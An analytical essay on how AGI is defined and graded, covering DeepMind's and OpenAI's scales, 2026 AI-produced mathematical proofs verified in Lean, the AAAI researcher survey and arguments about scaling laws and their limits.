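Unlike the matrix, their scale separates AlphaGo from the self-driving car, but it does not settle the hardest question, because the difference between G.3 and G.4 still depends on what counts as a domain and what it means to operate in one successfully. The scale is also coarse in the middle, where ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same grade even though Claude could operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference under other headings, such as the complexity of the goals a system can pursue.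 They do not separately measure how well a system does its tasks, so their grades can supplement the percentile levels but cannot replace them.

### AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a more basic objection, arguing that researchers should stop treating AGI as their field's main goal, however carefully anyone defines it. They describe six traps that lead researchers to choose goals badly, and argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

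One trap is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft set a threshold of at least $100 billion in profits, according to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Vague goals also lead to bad science, because nobody can design an experiment that would refute a claim about an undefined ability. And people may present the choice of which abilities are worth building as purely technical, when it depends on their values.

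Another trap is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the goal lottery, in which money, fashion or luck determines what researchers work on. Their example is the AI industry's enthusiasm for expert systems while researchers neglected deep learning for decades. They use "generality debt" to describe calling a tool general and putting off the decision about what it is for. The last trap is exclusion, in which a few companies with enormous computing resources set goals for technology that will affect everyone, with little input from the people affected or from other disciplines. They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them.

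They consider the reply that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps, and credit Morris and colleagues with trying to provide one. The 2023 paper separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and links particular risks to particular levels. For example, Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses but fewer harms from incompetence at Expert AGI. They associate the most extreme dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators, with Exceptional AGI and ASI.

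Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that people embrace AGI because they want a single vision to unite the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word carries more hype than a careful definition can remove. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps.

This is mainly an argument against pursuing AGI, and a scale can be useful even to people who don't want anyone to reach its top level. A government that hoped to prevent superintelligence would still need to know how close companies were to it. But the charge of generality debt does apply to the framework, because Morris and colleagues put off deciding which abilities matter when they left the list of tasks for later.

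Todd expects AGI to transform the economy, but he also recommends discussing more precise questions whenever possible, such as whether AI can automate programming, AI research or most remote work. He still sees a reason to mark the human level. He argues that AI below that level remains a tool that makes people more productive, while a system that could do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce.

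### Who controls the scale

A law or contract that takes effect when somebody builds AGI needs a definition of AGI that the people who wrote it cannot reinterpret in their own favor. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines whether existing definitions meet that need. It scores each one as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it provides a usable test, requires breadth, states the role of autonomy, specifies the standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the result, who certifies that a system meets it, who can check that decision, and who can change the rules.

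In Aguilera Briones's audit, DeepMind's framework scored high on breadth and autonomy and partial on the other criteria. The audit found no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing tests. DeepMind employees wrote the scale, the company has an interest in where its models are placed, and the only certification comes from the authors' own assessments. Outsiders have no formal way to verify or appeal a placement. Aguilera Briones stresses that this is not evidence that the authors chose the Emerging rating for strategic reasons.

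A company could have reasons to prefer either a high or a low rating. In discussing OpenAI's definition, Aguilera Briones notes that a company can benefit from saying AGI has arrived when it wants to raise money, and from saying it has not when it wants to avoid regulation.

"Levels of AGI" renamed its Virtuoso level Exceptional and explained the change in a footnote. This did no harm because the threshold stayed at the 99th percentile. But a revision could have moved the threshold in the same way, and a contract that relied on the scale would then have changed its meaning without the parties' agreement.

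Aguilera Briones worked alone in selecting the definitions for the audit and assigning every score, and acknowledges that independent evaluators have not yet tested the method. The scores therefore deserve less weight than the complaints about procedure, which anyone can check against what Morris and colleagues wrote.

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind announced a public competition on Kaggle, a data-science contest website, to build tests for their newer framework. The competition could produce a wider range of tasks than DeepMind would write alone, but writing them does not give contestants a say in what score would count as Competent AGI.

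## OpenAI's five stages and the test of original mathematics

OpenAI grades AI systems by the jobs they can do, while DeepMind compares their performance with people's. OpenAI's leaders presented a five-stage scale to their staff in July 2024, and Bloomberg reproduced the internal document. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the stages.

| Stage | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
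| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

At the same meeting, the leaders put OpenAI's own systems at stage 1 and "on the cusp" of stage 2. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a fuller definition, in which a reasoner is a system that does basic problem-solving as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools. The word "basic" makes this standard much less demanding than the doctorate suggests, and it is unclear whether the doctorate has to be in the subject of the problem. OpenAI published no test or passing score for any stage. Axios objected that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI itself.

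The stages describe roles, so a chatbot that answers a firm's email counts as an agent even if half its replies are wrong. Systems also need not reach the stages in order, because a model that answers a chemist's questions can aid in invention without acting on its own.

Whether AI has passed stage 4 depends on what "aid" means. A pocket calculator aids invention, and so does AlphaFold, which is narrow AI. If any such help counts, AI had passed stage 4 before OpenAI drew up the scale. A strict reading would require the system itself to do the inventing.

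OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months after the meeting, and agents that use tools followed. In September 2026 it claimed to have an "automated research intern". This label is another job title, and an intern ordinarily works under someone else's direction.

Mathematics offers the clearest test of the strict reading. A model cannot simply recall from its training data the answer to a problem that has been open for decades, and experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. OpenAI also had a practical reason to try open problems, since its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

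### What a proof checker can verify

Many of the new proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. The author, human or machine, writes a statement and then every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the ones before it. Authors can also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean.

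A proof that Lean accepts can still mislead in two ways. The formal statement may differ from the famous problem it is meant to express. For example, a theorem about "all primes" would be easy to prove if the file defined a prime so that only the number 2 qualifies. The proof may also rest on an extra assumption or leave a step unfinished. Both faults are easier to find than an error in a proof hundreds of pages long, because a reviewer has to inspect only the statement, the definitions and the list of assumptions. Lean does not establish that a result is new or important, and a proof it accepts may explain nothing to a human reader.

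Proofs without a formal version are slow to check. In February 2026 an OpenAI model attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by specialists. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), such answers are hard to verify without expert review. The specialists had already solved the problems, so First Proof tested whether a model could construct a long argument in a specialised field, not whether it could find something nobody knew.

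### From one conjecture to hundreds of papers

The first well-known discovery came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He had conjectured that among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI was evaluating the model when it produced the disproof, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which added ten further results in August.

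How much of the disproof counts as human work depends partly on the definition used. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers, quoted in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, observed that the model relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thought that no human should get credit for the solution. Human mathematicians also rely on other people's theorems, so this dependence does not by itself make a result unoriginal.

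In August, Anthropic's model Claude produced a result on the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of the prime numbers. According to the paper, which names Claude as its author, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Anthropic reports that Claude and another staff member wrote a Lean version in parallel, which passed comparator, a tool that tests whether a file proves the intended statement. Claude had originally been asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and the result was a byproduct. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved".

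In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem is whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's agents resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI said that finding the solution took about 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

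People did more than choose a problem from a list. OpenAI set its model on the Millennium problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing power, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Knowing that a problem can be solved helps, because it justifies a long and expensive search. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher also suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

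### The release of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same internal model. They form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

Some newspapers overstated the number of solved problems as 372. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems attempted. This is still an extraordinary rate for problems that specialists had failed to solve. But OpenAI did not disclose which problems the model failed on, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. Those failures would be the best evidence of what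 such a model cannot do.

OpenAI says people contributed very little beyond choosing the problems. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average computation was about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000 per result. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat the claims about single prompts as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the families.

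The proofs are easier to assess than the account of how the model found them. At first, 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code. Four days later, Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent, or about 156. OpenAI had promised to keep adding more, which may explain the increase. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research mathematics.

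The most important of the October results received the closest human attention. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Bernhard Riemann extended this function to complex numbers in 1859. Some of the points where it equals zero are easy to find and are called trivial. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real part is always 1/2.

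The positions of the zeros limit how irregular the primes can be. The usual estimate of the number of primes up to x is the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. The error in this estimate grows roughly like x^β, where β is the smallest number that no zero's real part exceeds, so a smaller β means more evenly spread primes. If the hypothesis holds, β is 1/2, its lowest possible value, and the estimate for the primes below 10^20 is off by less than 20 billion out of about 2.2 quintillion.

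OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states only that β is less than 1. Mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one.

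Work on this result departed from OpenAI's standard procedure, and a person edited the paper to make it more readable. Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology and other number theorists then worked through the argument, which relies partly on techniques Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered. They found no new concepts in it, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to need some. The proof instead connected old ideas in ways nobody had noticed, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

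### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17 million lines on his website, but no conventional paper. A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he thought would be unreadable.

Alpöge supplied the starting point, a new proof that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the task is to put an upper limit on the number of solutions to certain equations. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that equals zero to a high order m at every solution, meaning that its first m − 1 derivatives are also zero there. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting each one as many times as its order. N solutions count as at least N × m zeros, so N is at most d/m. The method needs derivatives, and whole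 numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense.

Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, proposing the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end and writes that it "far outpaced" him. In a footnote he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them might make no sense.

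The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz thought that Alpöge had clearly played a central role by telling Claude which ideas to explore. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints a news report in which Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Nobody else can yet say exactly how they divided the work, because the only account comes from Alpöge. He did not say which version of Claude he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

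There is much better evidence that the proof is correct. The groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it a day later and gave their reasons in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers then wrote a separate file containing only the Mathlib statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

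They also ran the exported proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false argument. The export mattered because Lean files can contain programs, and a malicious one might have interfered with the check.

Sutherland published his own record of the checks. All 175,187 files passed, and the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The hypothesis remains open for other kinds of L-function.

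Mathematicians therefore have very strong reasons to believe the theorem but, so far, little idea why it is true. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods for other mathematicians.

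The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the listing does not indicate doubt about this proof.

A rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, appeared on the same day. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His draft of about 900 pages is incomplete and takes a completely different approach. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers it credible and free of major gaps. If it holds up, a person working without AI could also have settled the question, though far more slowly.

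### Whether originality needs a new kind of machine

Few people expected machines to get this far so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. It also reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, Gowers thinks that AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a leading researcher within a year.

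These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only rearrange what they have read, at least if rearranging excludes discovery. Denning and Lewis mention sceptics who point to human creations that are not inferences from earlier knowledge. Theorems don't quite meet that standard, because they all follow from axioms that people already accept. But a standard that excludes all theorems would also make the greatest human mathematicians unoriginal.

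Tao described a more useful standard in March 2026. He said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them would almost certainly require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. The October proof is a good example of such a connection, and it shows that a machine can do highly original work by combining known ideas. Critics who expect models to get no further than recombining known ideas therefore have to explain why that is not enough.

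The November theorem is weaker evidence about what a machine can do alone, though it is more famous. Alpöge chose Stepanov's method as the template and says that he found the substitute for derivatives. The substitute may have been the decisive idea, or Claude's later steps may have been harder. Nobody can tell which, or whether the proof contains a new type of mathematics, until somebody can explain it.

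It is also uncertain how far these systems count as current methods. OpenAI attributes its October results to an "internal frontier model" and does not mention a new principle of learning. It began training that model on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It had not released the model when it published the papers, so outsiders could not inspect it for a new idea. Because the results improved steadily from February to October, the most likely explanation is more training and computation of a familiar kind, but this is an inference.

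A more serious reason for caution is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best with a reliable reward, and a proof checker can supply one for any number of attempts without a person to grade them. No such checker exists for a doctor's treatment plan or a historian's interpretation. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

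Alpöge's proof shows how much a result can depend on the checker. In a field without one, a 250,000-page argument that its own author did not fully understand would have been worthless, even if correct. The October release is more mixed evidence, because more than half of its families had no complete Lean proof, and experts could follow the argument for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by reading it. So the model can write some proofs that convince people without a checker, though it may have needed automatic checks during training to become so good.

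People also chose almost all the problems. Choosing well is a large part of research, since the choice can open a new field or waste a career. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, an open letter that followed the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned that AI companies were using open problems as benchmarks. They feared that this would close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The letter is mainly about the purpose of mathematics, but it also identifies abilities that a count of solved problems doesn't measure.

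One case offers a little evidence on the other side. Claude failed at the task it received in August, but it noticed that its work had produced something else of value, volunteered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Recognising an unexpected result is part of choosing what to work on, but this is only one case, and the company that built Claude reported it.

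David Holmes, who co-wrote a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, divides authorship into having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions about the work. He thinks a language model cannot fill all of these roles. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

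OpenAI's stage 4 doesn't require any particular one of these roles. If an innovator only has to aid in invention, AI has clearly reached the stage in mathematics, where about half of new papers now disclose some use of AI. Even on the strict reading, a system that proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis has invented something. The same system might not be an innovator in biology or engineering, but the scale can't record that difference because it gives each system a single stage across all fields.

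### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some people see proving the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of much more than mathematical skill. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material in order to prove it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. But Bostrom's machine was dangerous because of how it pursued its goal. Claude's contribution shows that a far less powerful system can help to prove the theorem, so the proof is weaker evidence of superintelligence than the comparison suggests.

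The proof also does not settle whether AGI exists, because it is an exceptional performance on only one kind of cognitive task. The 2026 claims that AGI had arrived rested on broader grounds. OpenAI suggested that it had when releasing Astra in September, and according to the commentary in Nature, language models already meet the standard people use to call one another intelligent. That standard allows for gaps in ability, since a mathematician who cannot plan a wedding still counts as generally intelligent. Todd objected to calling the models of spring 2026 AGI because they had too many such gaps, including some in skills that almost every adult has. The October and November results do little to answer his objection, since mathematics was not among the weaknesses he listed.

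OpenAI's own scale does not settle the matter either, because the term AGI does not appear on it. Goldman asked in 2024 whether AGI would begin at stage 4, stage 5 or a later, unannounced stage. The answer mattered commercially because Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before OpenAI attained AGI. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, its board would determine when that had happened. The board could therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to new systems by declaring that one of them was AGI, but not merely by announcing that OpenAI had reached stage 4 or 5.

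## The AAAI survey and the dispute over scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of AI researchers in March 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Of those who answered the question on AGI, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Scaling up means building the same kind of system with more computing power, more data and a larger network. Journalists have often cited the figure as evidence that AGI will need a conceptual breakthrough.

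### The question and the people who answered it

The survey accompanied a report by 24 experienced researchers, who worked on it between summer 2024 and spring 2025 under Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then AAAI's president. The survey received 475 responses, about a fifth from students (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, with most of the rest in Asia and Europe.

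The 76 per cent may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI, which includes robots. If a share in that range answered the questions on AGI, that would be about 150 to 260 people. AAAI warns that this self-selection may have biased the answers on embodied AI, and it could also have biased those on AGI.

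AAAI reports the result in one sentence, which defines neither AGI nor "current AI approaches". Some respondents may have taken the second phrase to mean only training larger language models on more text. Others may have included reasoning models and tools, or everything then called machine learning. Only respondents who read it in this widest sense were saying that AI needs a new principle. OpenAI released its first reasoning model while the panel was at work, so it is unclear how many respondents counted such models as current.

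News reports narrowed the phrase in different ways. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* described the question as about adding computing power and data to existing models. Digital Journal presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not lead to human-level AI.

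Other answers suggest that many respondents thought AI needed more symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logical statements. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that at least half of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic for it to reason as well as people. It is unclear how to measure that share. For example, when a language model writes a proof and the program Lean checks it, the checker is symbolic, but the proof comes mostly from a neural network.

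The panel also saw gaps in long-term planning, memory, causal reasoning and learning after training, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. But the panel's chapter on reasoning is less definite than the headlines about its survey. It lists as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning requires breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic methods.

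### Scaling laws

The case for scaling begins with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the network, the amount of pretraining text or the computing power, as long as the other two do not limit it. Each relationship is a power law, meaning that multiplying the quantity being increased by a given factor always multiplies the error by the same fraction.

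Some error will always remain because language is not fully predictable. Nobody can be sure which name will follow the words "My sister is called". Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) separated this part from the rest with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average error, E is the unavoidable part, N is the number of weights in the network and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes. If N grows while D stays the same, the last term does not shrink, so developers have to increase both.

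Training takes computing power, C, roughly proportional to N × D. If developers divide it well between a larger network and more text, the reducible error, L − E, falls as a power of C. If that error is proportional to C^(−0.05), for example, halving it requires multiplying C by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about a million. Ten times the computing power would remove only 11 per cent of the reducible error.

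This calculation is very sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues estimated about 0.05 for computing power, but they fitted the total error without separating out the unavoidable part. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimated constants imply about 0.15 for the reducible part, so halving that part would take about a hundred times the computing power.

Developers have been able to afford multiples like these. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), the computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes ten years. Genewein and colleagues also estimate growth in "effective compute", which counts gains from more efficient algorithms. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for greater investment and 3 for better algorithms, and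 round the product, 11.25, down to ten. At tenfold growth a year, a millionfold increase in effective compute would take six years.

Effective compute counts a better algorithm as if it were more hardware, so a breakthrough could look like ordinary scaling in the figures. However, Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. If they are right, refining known methods has been enough to sustain most of the growth in efficiency.

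### The bitter lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used the history of AI to argue for relying on computation. He wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In chess, massive search beat programs that copied how people understand the game. General methods also did better in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows.

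This history is a good reason to doubt that AI will need hand-written common sense like that in Lenat's Cyc. It does not show that today's way of learning is good enough, because another general method could make better use of the same computing power. Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right method. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they learn to imitate people when they should be learning from the results of their own actions. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on the results of their actions, but the weights normally stop changing once a model is in use.

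### From prediction error to abilities

Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses text, while the levels of AI depend on what a system can do. A small change in error can make a large difference to an ability, so gradual improvement can look as if a new skill has suddenly appeared. Suppose a program needs 100 correct lines, and a model gets each line right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will write the whole program correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per line it will succeed 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it will succeed 90 per cent of the time.

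A model's average error can also fall without the model getting any better at, say, diagnosing illness, because the average covers every word in the text and slight gains on names and stock phrases reduce it. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive of capabilities over a limited range but note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down. Knowing how much it takes to halve the error is therefore not enough to work out how far away any particular ability is.

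Reasoning models also let developers use more computing power while the model is answering. A model can write a longer chain of steps, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding and someone or something can recognise a successful attempt.

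OpenAI's mathematical results came after this change, so they are not evidence that pretraining alone would have been enough. The AAAI respondents may have been right about larger pretraining runs but underestimated what developers could do by combining them with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### Limits of data, energy and money

Critics of scaling point out that its inputs cannot grow at the present rate forever. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by humans was about 300 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. It expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. In the formula above, D would then stop growing, and larger networks alone would bring smaller and smaller gains.

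Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly by having models generate their own data as they act in simulations and in the real world. AlphaGo Zero is an encouraging precedent, since it learned Go without using any human games. But the rules of Go determine who has won each game. Where there is no comparable way to check results, a model that learns from its own output may also learn its mistakes.

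Money is a firmer limit. If investment keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, it will be almost 100 times larger in five years. Digital Journal puts current spending on hardware and energy in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Starting from $200 billion a year, spending would reach nearly $20 trillion, about two-thirds of the annual output of the United States economy. If power use grew as fast as investment, the successor to a one-gigawatt data centre would need almost 100 gigawatts after five years, about three times Britain's average consumption.

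The usual reply is that slower investment would not stop progress. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, even without growth in investment, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the likely result "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the mental work that AI can already do becomes a cheap commodity. This is strong support for the claim that AI will spread, but weaker evidence that it will reach AGI, because lower costs do not give AI the abilities it lacks.

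According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on AAAI's panel, told New Scientist that the vast investment in scaling seemed misplaced because no comparable effort had gone into understanding the systems. This criticism could be right even if scaling works.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If these limits were already holding AI back, progress should have slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one of the broadest ways to check whether it has. Epoch AI uses results from many benchmarks to estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, giving each model a single score. This lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks, which matters because the best models already score near the maximum on many of the older ones.

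| Model | Date | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. So there was no sign of a plateau in the year and a half after AAAI's survey.

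The index does not show that scaling will keep working when its inputs grow more slowly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the index has risen about 15 points for each tenfold increase, so a slowdown in spending would probably slow the index too. Developers also optimise their models for benchmarks, and the index leaves out abilities that no benchmark tests, so no score on it marks the arrival of AGI. Progress has been faster since 2024, but it is unclear whether this required a new idea, because the speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which may or may not count as a new idea.

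### Roitblat's argument about human help

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues that AI models succeed because people have already done the difficult part of each problem. He calls this "anthropogenic debt", and thinks that ending this dependence will take discoveries nobody has made yet. His objection would apply even if data, energy and money were unlimited.

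Roitblat's argument relies on the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as chess, has a defined starting point, permitted moves and a clear test of success. An ill-structured problem, such as responding to climate change, has none of these, and much of the work is deciding what the problem is. Roitblat thinks that current AI can solve an ill-structured problem only after people have turned it into a well-structured one.

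Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the design of the network, the training task and the prompt. He lists only one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of its parameters. He also criticises a medical study that compared the diagnoses of a language model with those of doctors who could use one. The researchers had spent a long time refining the model's prompt, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. In his view, the study measured the skill of the people writing the prompts.

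Roitblat expects models to have particular trouble with insight problems, which become easy only when the solver sees them in a new way. In one such problem, the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A computer could try every arrangement, but the colours of the squares are enough to show that none can work. Each domino covers one dark and one light square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. The same reasoning applies to larger boards.

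Roitblat claimed that current models could repeat insights from their training data but could not solve an insight problem whose answer nobody knew. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against this, since no one had written a disproof of Erdős's conjecture for the model to copy.

The list of 17 human contributions is also a weaker objection than it looks, because it gives every decision equal weight. A model's knowledge of grammar or chemistry all comes from training. Designers choose to represent words as lists of numbers, but training determines the numbers. People don't design their own brains either, and they learn most of what they know from others.

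Roitblat has a better case about who chooses and defines the problems. People selected almost all of OpenAI's mathematical problems, and those problems already had precise statements. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, but a programmer can check that result by running the program. A harder test would be to put a model in charge of a hospital's waiting list and see whether it could work out what was causing the delays.

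Whether failing such a test would rule out AGI depends on the definition. Roitblat requires AGI to cover the full range of human problem solving, from framing a problem to checking the solution. Under the definition used here, AGI has to match a person at most cognitive tasks, and many people work mainly on problems that someone else has framed. A model could therefore be AGI and still depend on people to frame some of its problems.

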